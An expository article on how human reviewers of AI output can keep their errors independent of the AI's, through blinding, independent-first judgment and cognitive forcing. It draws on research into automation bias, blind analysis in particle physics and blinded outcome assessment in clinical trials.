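# Blinding, independent-first judgment and cognitive forcing in human review of AI

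## Why a reviewer's errors should differ from the AI's

In human review of AI output, a person (the reviewer) judges whether an AI system's answer is right before anyone acts on it. For example, radiologists check scans on which software has marked a suspected tumor, and content moderators check posts that a classifier has labeled as hate speech. The reviewer is there to catch the AI's mistakes, and even an accurate reviewer will fail at this if they make the same mistakes as the AI. If each gets one item in ten wrong, and it is always the same item, the reviewer catches nothing. Some procedures therefore aim to keep the reviewer's judgment independent of the AI's, for instance by hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has written one down. Physicists and clinical trial researchers used such procedures long before there was AI output to review.

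In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a suggested value for the company's CO2 emissions, and asked them to accept or correct the value. The researchers controlled the suggestions instead of using a live model. Suppose a real AI did this task and misread one table in ten, while a reviewer working alone would misread one in five. Although the reviewer is less accurate, if their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will still correctly read four out of five tables that the AI got wrong, and the mismatch between the two readings will show that the table needs another look.

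### The chance that both are wrong

Call the AI's error rate p and the reviewer's q. If the errors have nothing to do with each other, both judges are wrong on a share pq of the items. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use the term "excess joint error" for any overlap beyond that product. The excess is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables, "the AI is wrong" and "the reviewer is wrong". Dividing it by their standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)), turns it into a correlation, φ. At φ = 0 an AI error leaves the reviewer no more likely to err than usual; as φ approaches 1, the two err on the same items. Rearranging gives

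P(both wrong) = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

For the emissions tables, p is 0.1 and q is 0.2, so pq is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. If φ is 0, the reviewer and the AI are both wrong on 2% of tables. If φ is 0.4, the second term adds 4.8 percentage points, raising that share to 6.8%.

| Share of tables | φ = 0 | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 76.8% |
| Only the AI wrong | 8% | 3.2% |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 18% | 13.2% |
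| Both wrong | 2% | 6.8% |

Neither the AI's accuracy nor the reviewer's changes between the columns, but the reviewer is a less useful check when φ is higher. The reviewer correctly reads 80% of the tables that the AI misread when φ is 0, but only 32% when φ is 0.4. A φ of that size is realistic, since Shi and colleagues measured 0.41 between models and people working without AI help.

Dependence also makes agreement misleading. Suppose that whenever the AI and the reviewer both misread a table, they give the same wrong reading. They then agree on 74% of tables when φ is 0 and on 83.6% when φ is 0.4. The higher agreement looks like an improvement, but the share of agreed readings that are wrong rises from 2.7% to 8.1%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls it "correlation neglect" when a decision-maker treats such agreement as independent corroboration and so counts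 the same evidence twice.

Practical systems can depend heavily on this assumption. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a pipeline for historical documents that automatically accepts a label when two models agree and sends only the disagreements to people. Its upper bound on the rate of wrong labels accepted this way is the product of the two models' error rates, which holds only if their failures are uncorrelated. The designers try to avoid correlated failures by pairing a model that recognizes printed characters with one that interprets text and images together. If φ were still 0.4, the true rate could be more than three times the bound at the error rates in the table above.

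In the extreme case, the reviewer copies the AI. The reviewer's error rate then drops from 20% to 10%, φ rises to 1, and both are wrong on the same 10% of tables. The reviewer is now more accurate but catches none of the AI's errors.

### What seeing the answer does to a reviewer

Few reviewers copy the AI's answer outright, but several things push them towards it once they have seen it. The best studied is anchoring, in which a number or answer someone has already seen influences their later judgment. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), where I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. Someone who first says 40, sees 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

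In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Giving advice about half the weight is generally rational if the advice is sound and independent, and the experts did become more accurate overall with the AI's help. The problem for review is that people anchor on the AI's estimate even when it is wrong.

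Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person adopts wrong output. In the pathology experiment, wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct estimate at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that earlier medical studies reported. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

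Part of the explanation is that correcting errors takes effort. Beck and colleagues varied how much work it took to correct a suggested emissions figure, and participants let more wrong figures through when they had to supply a correction as well as flag the error. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect. People skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people favorable to automation. The theory behind the experiment comes from survey research on dependent verification, where staff who check another person's coding of an answer tend to let it stand. Beck and colleagues also cite Fort and Sagot's earlier finding that errors in machine-suggested labels are more systematic than the errors people make when labeling from scratch. A rise in φ would produce roughly this pattern in the finished data.

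A displayed answer may also narrow the search for evidence, because the reviewer looks where the AI points, but the evidence for this is thin and mixed. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. When the box was correct, the radiologists found the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and then looked at more of the lungs, by 10.5 percentage points. An earlier mammography study by Gommers and colleagues found the reverse, as readers looked at less of the breast when they had AI support. In the chest study, all three radiologists read with the boxes first and without them second, so they may simply have been quicker the second time. The result also leaves out the images that matter most for review, those where the AI was wrong.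 On the 12 X-rays that had a lesion but no box, one radiologist was right on 8 without the AI display and on 2 with it, while the other two did slightly better with it. The first radiologist's results are consistent with omission errors, but one reader and 12 images prove little.

The last effect is that people decline to answer less often when they have AI advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated feature, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%.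 In the final experiment, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, they were 35% and 1%.

Financial incentives helped a little in that final experiment, where participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The payments doubled the share of correct answers among people shown the AI's advice, from 7% to 14%, so some of them could evidently do better with an incentive. With the payments in place, people who saw the AI's answer declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those who did not see it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people who were not paid for accuracy reported an average of 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

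The researchers deliberately chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost never got right, so that sensible trust in a reliable tool could not explain the results. This makes the change in willingness to answer easy to interpret, but it also means that the drop in accuracy (from 27.5% correct to 9.2%, without payments) is not an estimate of what AI assistance does in general. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. If they do, the loss matters for review even with a good AI. A reviewer's "I don't know" is a reason to pass an item on to someone else, as is a disagreement with the AI (sending a disagreement to a further judge is called adjudication). A reviewer who was unsure but became confident because of the AI's answer gives neither signal.

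### Dependence that hiding the answer leaves in place

Anchoring, automation bias and similar effects occur only if the reviewer has seen the AI's answer, so hiding it removes them. Hiding the answer does not bring φ to zero, because two judges who never see each other's answers can still get the same items wrong.

One reason two judges make the same errors is that they learned from the same material or by the same methods. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) shows this with software that detects AI-written text. On a standard test set, misses correlated at φ = 0.43 between two detectors in the Pangram family, but at 0.27 between one of them and an unrelated detector, Binoculars-Falcon. Across 1.77 million human-written pages, the two unrelated detectors both wrongly flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. So two judges' errors can be correlated on one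 type of item and independent on another.

People make some of the same errors as AI models, but models share more errors with each other. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on spotting synthetic legal evidence. Correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between models across 999 images, and at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any single model. People and models presumably share some errors because some fakes are harder for everyone.

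Shared sources and faulty inputs also lead a reviewer to make the same errors as the AI. A reviewer who checks an AI's claim against the web page it came from will confirm any mistake on that page. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) gives visual artifacts and particular subpopulations as cases where a person and a model may share systematic failures. In the emissions task, suppose a company report prints "tonnes" where it should have "thousand tonnes". The AI and the reviewer both copy the wrong figure, regardless of who goes first. An engineer who knows roughly what a cement plant emits would question the number, and so would someone who had the company's regulatory filing. Measuring φ with the AI's answer hidden and again with it visible is a practical way to separate the effect of shared causes from the effect of seeing the answer. Any dependence that remains when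 the answer is hidden comes from shared causes and needs a remedy other than blinding.

### Four interventions and what to measure

Blinding means withholding information that could sway a judge, such as the AI's answer or the group a patient belongs to. In independent-first judgment, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's. In the usual alternative, AI-first order, the reviewer sees the AI's answer before or while forming a judgment. A cognitive forcing function is a step in a decision that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think, such as a delay. These categories overlap, since requiring the reviewer to answer first also forces thought. All of them address the effects of exposure to the AI's answer. Choosing reviewers with different expertise, meaning training and knowledge that differ from what the AI has to go on, instead addresses the causes of error that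 the reviewer and the AI share.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, trace cognitive forcing to medical research on diagnostic error, which suggested that doctors often go wrong through bias and faulty synthesis of what they know, more than through ignorance. One response was to teach clinicians about these pitfalls in advance. Another was to intervene at the moment of decision, with a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis) or a requirement to rule out an alternative explicitly. In the studies they cite, intervening at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did. Buçinca and colleagues then tested cognitive forcing with AI advice. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, and the most effective ones were the least popular.

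Whether any of these interventions is worth having depends on several outcomes, and they need not move together.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of final answers that are right |
| Overreliance | Accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong |
| Underreliance | Rejecting an AI's answer when it is right |
| Correction rate | The share of the AI's errors on which the reviewer gives the right answer |
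| Time | How long the reviewer takes per item |
| Effort | How mentally demanding the reviewer finds the work |
| Acceptance | How far reviewers like and trust the procedure and are willing to use it |

A reviewer can reject an AI's wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one, so correction rate is not simply the reverse of overreliance. Overall accuracy can also rise while corrections fall sharply. Suppose an AI errs on 10% of items, and a reviewer who doesn't see its answers is right 80% of the time, both on the items the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. Showing the reviewer the AI's answers raises the reviewer's accuracy to 95% on the items the AI got right and halves it to 40% on the items the AI got wrong. The reviewer now corrects half as many AI errors, yet overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89.5%. Most people would report this as a success, although the AI alone would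 have scored 90%.

Overreliance is harder to measure than its definition suggests. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, of which 13 measured overreliance and 8 underreliance. The traditional measure counts every accepted AI error as overreliance, including errors the reviewer would have made alone. Two newer measures avoid this by using only items where either the reviewer's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often a reviewer who started out wrong switches to the AI's right answer, and relative self-reliance is how often a reviewer who started out right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong. Both require a recorded first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments asked for one before showing any advice. But asking for a first answer is itself independent-first judgment,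 one of the treatments for overreliance. Much of the published evidence on overreliance therefore comes from people who had already received that treatment, and may well understate how much a reviewer relies on an AI whose answer is on the screen from the start.

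## Blind analysis in experimental physics

A physicist measuring a known quantity is in much the same position as a reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer, because the physicist can compare each new result with a value from theory or earlier experiments. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes what often happens when a result disagrees with the accepted value. The experimenter looks for a bug, probably finds one, and keeps finding and fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Each fix may be sound, but the search ends at agreement, so any errors that pushed the result towards the accepted value stay in. Physicists call this stopping bias, and blind analysis prevents it by hiding the result until the analysis is finished.

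Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, looked for signs of bias in the published history of four quantities, including the neutron lifetime. They tested whether measurements lay closer to the averages accepted at the time or to the modern values, using chi-squared, the sum of squared distances from the reference value in units of each measurement's stated uncertainty. Chi-squared should be about 83 if the measurements scatter as their uncertainties imply. It was 131 for the averages accepted at the time and 250 for the modern values, so the measurements were closer to what physicists already believed. Klein and Roodman do not treat this as proof of bias, because experiments that use the same technique also share its undiscovered errors. Similarly, when a reviewer and an AI make the same mistake, the AI may have influenced the reviewer, or both may have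 erred for the same reason.

Bias can also enter through the choice of data. Particle physicists select events using "cuts", requirements that an event must meet to count, and often a range of cut values would work equally well. Klein and Roodman work through a case with 2,500 events and ten cuts. If the experimenter can see the result and picks cuts that each keep, on average, 1% too many events in the region of interest, the cuts create an apparent signal of three standard deviations where there is none. BenZvi describes a more obvious case in *Physics 403*, a university statistics course. One group reported that the peak produced by a particle called the A2 had split in two. Whenever a batch of data lacked the split, the experimenters checked the instrument, found something wrong and threw the batch out. They did not run those checks on batches that showed the split. Follow-up data did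 not show the split.

### Hiding a region, a number or a count

What physicists hide depends on the experiment. In a search for a very rare event, they usually hide the region of the data where the event would appear, called the box. The E791 team at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York pioneered this method around 1990, while searching for a neutral kaon decay that the accepted theory did not predict. The team used simulations to find where such decays would fall on a plot of mass against sideways momentum. They hid that area, tuned their selection criteria on events outside it, and only then looked inside. They found no events, which gave an upper limit on how often the decay happens. Klein and Roodman advise making the box larger than the expected signal region, because the final region can be smaller than the box but not larger. The background inside the box must also be predictable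 from events outside it. The method does not work in a search for an unknown particle, because nobody knows where to put the box.

A secret offset suits the precise measurement of a single number. The KTeV experiment measured a tiny difference between the behavior of matter and antimatter, on which two earlier experiments disagreed by about 2.5 standard deviations. Its fitting program displayed

shown value = s × true value + C

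where C was a secret random number and s was secretly either +1 or −1. C came from a distribution about 30 to 60 times as wide as the precision KTeV was aiming for, so the shown value gave almost nothing away. Differences remained informative, though. If a new cut changed the true value by some amount, the shown value changed by the same amount, and the analysts could see how sensitive their result was. The secret sign kept them from knowing which way it had moved. In practice they had to remove the sign early to finish evaluating their errors, but they kept C hidden until a week before they announced the result.

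Graphs can reveal a number that the software hides. In the BABAR experiment, which compared matter with antimatter, the result was visible as a difference between two curves. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes how the team flipped one curve and shifted both by a hidden amount before anyone looked at them.

If the result is a count of events, physicists can hide it by adding fake events or removing real ones. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, which measured neutrinos from the sun, used both approaches. It included an unknown number of neutrons produced by cosmic rays, which looked almost exactly like its signal, and withheld an undisclosed share of all its data, between 20% and 40%. The analysts could study every kind of event without learning the total. Their final figure was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimeter per second, close to the 5.09 million from the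 observatory's first phase, and the blinding prevented them from steering their result toward that earlier figure. The dark matter experiment LUX used a related method that Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* calls "salting", in which scientists outside the analysis added simulated signals to the data.

Analysts settle their cuts, corrections, background estimates and method of calculation before removing any of these blinds. At BABAR, colleagues reviewed the work and asked for changes while the result was still hidden, and a review committee or a wider group of analysts decided when to reveal it.

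Physicists disagree somewhat about what may change in an analysis after the result is revealed. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) holds that, for the analysis to be fully blind, the collaboration must accept the result without altering any step. Klein and Roodman would allow some changes. If the hidden signal region turns out to contain events that are plainly background because someone forgot an obvious cut, the team can keep the events and report a weaker limit, or apply the cut, state openly that it did so late and assess the statistical effect. It may not adjust cuts to include or exclude particular events. Klein and Roodman see "no reason to publish a result known to be wrong" merely because the analysis was blind. Their rule seems better, provided the published account separates decisions made before the reveal from those made after it.

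### The secret clock of muon g−2

The muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, used both hardware and software to hide its result from the analysts. A muon is like an electron but heavier, and it acts like a tiny magnet. The magnet's strength depends on a number, g, which would be exactly 2 in the simplest theory but is raised slightly by interactions with other particles. If the excess, a = (g − 2)/2, differs from the predicted value, unknown particles may be responsible. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a difference that grew to about 3.5 standard deviations as the calculations improved. The Fermilab analysts therefore knew in advance which values would confirm or rule out a possible discovery.

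In the experiment, muons circle a magnetized ring while the direction of their spin slowly turns relative to their direction of travel. Each muon decays into a positron (and particles that escape), and detectors record more high-energy positrons when the spin points forwards. The count over time is a falling curve with a regular ripple:

N(t) = N₀ e^(−t/τ) [1 + A cos(ωt − θ)]

Here τ is the muon's lifetime in the ring, A the height of the ripple and θ its starting phase. The analysts want ω, the ripple's frequency, because they can divide it by a measure of the magnetic field and multiply by known constants to get a.

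The experiment measured frequency using the clock behind the detectors' electronics. This clock would normally tick 40 million times a second (40 MHz), but it ran at a secret rate f between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. Anyone who assumed 40 MHz got a frequency too high by a factor of 40/f, an error of 25 to 75 parts per million. The disputed gap between theory and experiment was only about 2 parts per million, so the analysts could fit the curve and test the fit as much as they liked without learning which side of the dispute their result favored.

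They had many judgment calls to make in the meantime. For example, two low-energy positrons that hit a detector almost together can register as one high-energy positron. This happens more often early on, when the ring holds more muons, and it shifts the fitted frequency if nobody corrects for it. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how five teams handled such problems with four ways of reconstructing the hits. One of these tracks the total energy in the detector and needs no explicit correction for overlapping positrons.

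Each team also had its own secret software offset, so it could not check its frequency against another team's and stop when they matched. After the teams had finished and others had reviewed their work, all the teams switched to a common secret offset, which let them compare their results with each other but not with the theory or with Brookhaven's result. Klein and Roodman recommend this arrangement because it lets a collaboration resolve disagreements between teams before anyone knows the answer. They also consider independent teams alone a less direct protection against bias than blinding, although the two work well together.

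The collaboration published in three stages, each with a hidden clock rate. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021) used about 5% of the eventual data, and *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.20 ppm* (2023) added another 26%. The final result, announced in 2025, was a = 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. The range of possible clock rates was almost 400 times as wide as that uncertainty.

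All three Fermilab results agreed with each other and with Brookhaven's. The analysts could not see their answers, so they could not steer them towards the earlier results. This makes the agreement stronger evidence than it would be if the analyses had been open. But Brookhaven and Fermilab used the same basic technique, and blinding would not remove an error built into it.

### A fake gravitational wave

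Planting a fake signal tests whether a team would recognize a real one, which a secret offset does not. In 2010, five years before anyone directly detected a gravitational wave, a few insiders planted a fake one in the data of LIGO and Virgo, observatories in the United States and Italy. They moved the detectors' mirrors in step to imitate the signal from two dense objects spiraling together (*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, 2011). The analysts knew that insiders might plant a signal, but not whether or when they would.

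*Gravitational Waves* (2012) recounts that nearly everyone was soon convinced that the signal, nicknamed the Big Dog, was either genuine or planted. The collaboration then spent an extreme amount of time and effort analyzing it and writing up the results before the "opening of the envelope" revealed that it had been planted. With the injection removed, the data contained no gravitational wave above the noise. The team passed the test, but the test was flawed because the insiders had made the signal with slightly outdated software, which gave it some puzzling features.

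*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that, in an earlier round, a data-quality rule vetoed one of two planted signals because ground vibrations were high at the time. The collaboration thought it would probably have pursued the candidate anyway and ruled out the vibrations as its cause. That may be right, but the collaboration made this judgment after learning the answer, which blinding is meant to prevent.

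### Why blinding did not save OPERA

In September 2011, physicists on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos were traveling faster than light. The particles came from CERN, 730 km away, and seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The difference was six standard deviations from the expected value of zero.

Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, explain that they blinded their analysis by deliberately using settings from 2006, which left out several known delays in the timing equipment and used an outdated distance. This gave the neutrinos an absurd lead over light of 1,048.5 nanoseconds. After calibrating the equipment and surveying the distance, they unblinded the result and applied corrections totaling −987.8 nanoseconds. This was arguably a weaker blind than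 a random secret number, since a well-informed colleague could have estimated the missing corrections, but nobody had tuned the result towards the expected answer.

The cause was a badly connected optical fiber that carried the time signal to the detector's master clock. Adam and colleagues reported in a revised version of their paper that the signal had been taking about 73 nanoseconds longer than they assumed. A smaller clock fault had partly offset the error. With both corrected, the neutrinos' lead fell to 6.5 nanoseconds, well within the uncertainty. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports a repeat measurement with an improved timing system, in which the lead was 0.6 nanoseconds, again consistent with the speed of light.

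Blinding could not catch this error, because every analyst used the same wrong delay whether or not they could see the answer. The fiber's delay was not among the values the team updated when it unblinded the analysis. According to the physicist Strassler, the collaboration had not checked the timing that way since 2007. Klein and Roodman had warned six years earlier that blind analysis removes only the experimenter's bias, not faults in the instruments.

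A second instrument did help date OPERA's timing fault. Some cosmic-ray particles pass through both OPERA and LVD, a neighboring detector 160 meters away with its own timing. The difference between the two recorded times jumped in August 2008 and dropped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fiber. The fault therefore began before OPERA took any of the data behind its claim.

OPERA's physicists also had a strong reason to keep looking for an error, since hardly anyone believed the result. If the same fault had turned a surprising answer into the expected one, it might have gone unnoticed for years.

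### Costs, and review without a frozen procedure

An absurd answer is often the first sign of a bug, and blinding hides absurd answers along with welcome ones. It can also prevent ordinary checks. BABAR's analysts could not draw their fitted curve over the data, because the curve would have revealed the answer, so they examined the differences between the two instead. Other checks have to wait until the result is unblinded. Klein and Roodman say that in their examples blinding slowed the work only because people checked it more carefully, but they chose examples of successful blind analyses.

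They take the risk of missing something unexpected more seriously. The physicist Burt Richter told them about a search for a rare pion decay in which his team concentrated on reducing the background, because the limit from an earlier experiment suggested that any signal would be minute. Then he heard that a group at CERN had seen a signal about a hundred times larger than that limit. The signal was in his own data too, and he could have seen it on the first day. Hiding the region of the data where a signal is expected can lead to the same mistake, although looking openly at a small sample of the data would reveal a signal that large.

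The psychologist MacCoun and the Nobel-winning physicist Perlmutter (2015) argued in *Nature* that other sciences should adopt blind analysis. They think it helps researchers consider the opposite of what they expect. They say it is technically difficult to hide the result while preserving the features that the analysis needs, and they ask why researchers would volunteer for a method that makes desirable results harder to get. They propose, among other measures, grants to test which forms of blinding work. Physics could also benefit from such tests, since Klein and Roodman's evidence of past bias is circumstantial.

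These methods are hard to transfer to the review of AI output for a more basic reason. Klein and Roodman note that none of their techniques suits an analysis in which a person inspects events one by one, which is how most reviewers work. A radiologist cannot decide today how to read each of tomorrow's scans and then apply those decisions mechanically. With independent-first judgment, the reviewer can still freeze each answer before seeing the AI's and record any later change. Blinded assessors in clinical trials already judge patients one at a time without a fully frozen procedure. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blinding takes two parties, one to hide the result and one to do the analysis. In AI review, the software that displays the AI's answers could also hide them.

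The remedy for stopping bias doesn't require hiding anything. BenZvi tells students to ask, before they look at the data, what they would check if they found a large anomaly, and then to run those checks whatever they find. Someone reviewing an AI's reading of company emissions tables might decide in advance to check the units and compare each figure with the previous year's, even if the reading looks right. Similarly, programmers can set their criteria before they see AI-written code.

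Planted signals carry over most directly to human review of AI. An organization can estimate how often a reviewer corrects errors by slipping AI answers it knows are wrong into the reviewer's normal work and counting how many are corrected. The planted errors have to resemble those the current AI makes, or the estimate won't apply to it. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may also mistake a real error for a test, so they need to report errors even when they suspect a test, as the LIGO team did with a signal that many of them suspected was fake.

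## Blinded outcome assessment in clinical trials

In a randomized clinical trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to the new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the usual care. An outcome assessor then judges how each patient has fared, for example whether a wound has healed. Assessors judge cases one at a time, as reviewers of AI output do. A blinded assessor does not know which treatment the patient received.

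Researchers can also blind the patients, the staff who treat them and the data analysts. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) reviews evidence that patients who know they are in the control group drop out more often, and that unblinded staff may treat the two groups differently. Surgeons are hard to blind, but *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* (2018) describes trials in which the manufacturer prepared each delivery device with or without an implant, so that the surgeon could not tell whether it contained one. Blinding differs from allocation concealment, which keeps the people enrolling patients from knowing the next assignment and choosing patients to suit it.

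The assessor is the closest match to a reviewer, because both judge a case that someone or something else has already handled. Knowing the treatment group does not help an assessor see whether a wound has closed, so hiding it should not reduce accuracy. But an AI's answer is often right, so a reviewer who never sees it loses useful information.

### The same patients, judged twice

Some trials use both a blinded and an unblinded assessor for the same outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, combined 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were binary (success or failure), and most required judgment, such as whether a fracture had healed. The researchers excluded trials in which the two assessors could see each other's results.

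For each trial they calculated the odds ratio twice. This is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds of failure without it, so a value below 1 favors the treatment. They then compared the two:

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

A ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The average ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Measured in risks instead of odds, the exaggeration was 22%.

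A few misjudgments can produce a bias of this size. Suppose 100 patients get a new wound treatment and 100 do not. A blinded assessor finds 20 unhealed wounds in the treated group and 30 in the other, which gives an odds ratio of (20/80)/(30/70), or 0.58. An unblinded assessor agrees except on six treated patients, whose wounds they judge healed. The odds ratio is now (14/86)/(30/70), or 0.38, and the ratio of the two odds ratios is 0.65. The assessors agree on 97% of patients, but the six disagreements are enough to make a statistically nonsignificant result significant.

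In the real trials, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias, so most of the disagreements presumably cancelled out. An organization that compares reviewers who see the AI's answers with reviewers who don't could likewise find high agreement despite serious bias.

The unblinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded assessors with both groups, and more so with patients who had received the new treatment. They recorded 18% fewer failures in the control group and 35% fewer in the treated group.

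Hróbjartsson's team also studied ratings on a scale, such as a severity score, and times to an event, such as how long a disease takes to get worse.

| Outcome | Trials pooled | Average exaggeration by unblinded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 21 | 36% (odds ratio) |
| Rating on a scale | 16 | 0.23 standard deviations |
| Time to an event | 7 | 27% (hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur) |

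The figure for scales, which *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) also reports, is large relative to the treatment effect. Blinded assessors found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, and unblinded assessors inflated it by about two thirds. The largest bias occurred in a trial whose scale normally produces close agreement between raters, so training reviewers to agree with one another is no substitute for blinding them.

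The 27% figure for time-to-event outcomes needs more caution, because it comes from only seven of the 11 trials with usable results in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014). Together, the 11 trials showed no significant bias. The other four compared an oral drug for an eye infection with the same drug given intravenously, and their unblinded assessors tended to favor the older intravenous form, presumably because they expected it to work better. Separating the two groups is reasonable, but the researchers already knew from their 2012 work that trials of this drug tended to be biased in the opposite direction to the rest. The direction of the bias evidently depends on what the assessor expects, which is why Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their averages to correct the results of individual trials.

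In this design, both assessors judge the same patients, who had the same treatment in the same hospitals, so neither the patients nor the treatment can explain a difference in results. The assessors may still differ in ways other than blinding, for instance if one examines the wound and the other sees a photograph. All 21 trials had at least one possible problem of this kind, although none clearly affected the results. To rate these problems fairly, the researchers used copies of the trial reports with the blinded and unblinded results blanked out.

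### Why MetaBLIND found no average effect

Few trials use two assessors, so most research on blinding compares different trials. The largest study to separate the effects of blinding patients, staff and assessors is MetaBLIND, by a team that again included Hróbjartsson. Its paper, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), compared blinded trials with unblinded ones within each of 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials on one medical question. The meta-analyses included 1,153 trials in total.

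The comparison of blinded and unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes covered 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval of 0.86 to 1.18. On average, trials with unblinded assessors did not report larger benefits. The result surprised the researchers, but they recommend that trials continue to use blinding until someone replicates the study.

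One possible explanation is confounding, where blinded and unblinded trials also differ in other ways that affect their results. Trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data. Those differences would normally exaggerate the apparent effect of blinding, and adjusting for them one at a time changed little. To hide a real bias, a confounder would have to work in the opposite direction. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest this could happen if trials run under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients and little control over whether they follow the treatment, are less likely to use blinding and also find smaller benefits.

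Comparisons between trials can be misleading. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* (2025) covers 237 late-stage cancer trials, of which 111 had independent radiologists read the scans without knowing the treatment. Those 111 had 1.84 times the other trials' odds of meeting their main goal. Blinding should remove exaggerated benefits, so it probably didn't cause this success. Perhaps sponsors pay for independent readings when they have a promising drug.

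The average bias a study finds also depends on its mix of outcomes. An assessor can hardly misjudge whether a patient has died, so including many objective outcomes lowers the average. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pools four earlier comparisons between trials that analyzed objective and subjective outcomes together, and it also found a ratio of 1.01. The mix of outcomes explains less of MetaBLIND's result, because its main analysis of assessors excluded objective outcomes, though it included some that require little judgment, such as heart rate. Even for highly subjective outcomes, MetaBLIND found no sign of the expected bias. The ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.63, but the data were too sparse to rule the bias out.

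Poor reporting could also hide an effect. Published reports often don't make clear who was blind, and "double-blind" has no fixed meaning. When a report called a placebo-controlled drug trial double-blind, Moustgaard and colleagues assumed that its assessors were blind unless the report stated otherwise. They had too few trials with definite information to analyze those separately. If 20% of the trials in each group were mislabeled, a true ratio of 0.64 would appear as about 0.77, so mislabeling on that scale would hide part of a large bias but not all of it.

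Both results are compatible with an average exaggeration of 4% to 14%, because their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96. They may differ because they describe different sets of trials, and researchers may be more likely to use two assessors when they are worried about bias. The comparisons within trials are good evidence that knowing the treatment can seriously distort an assessor's judgments, but MetaBLIND gives reason to doubt that the distortion is as large as 36% in a typical trial.

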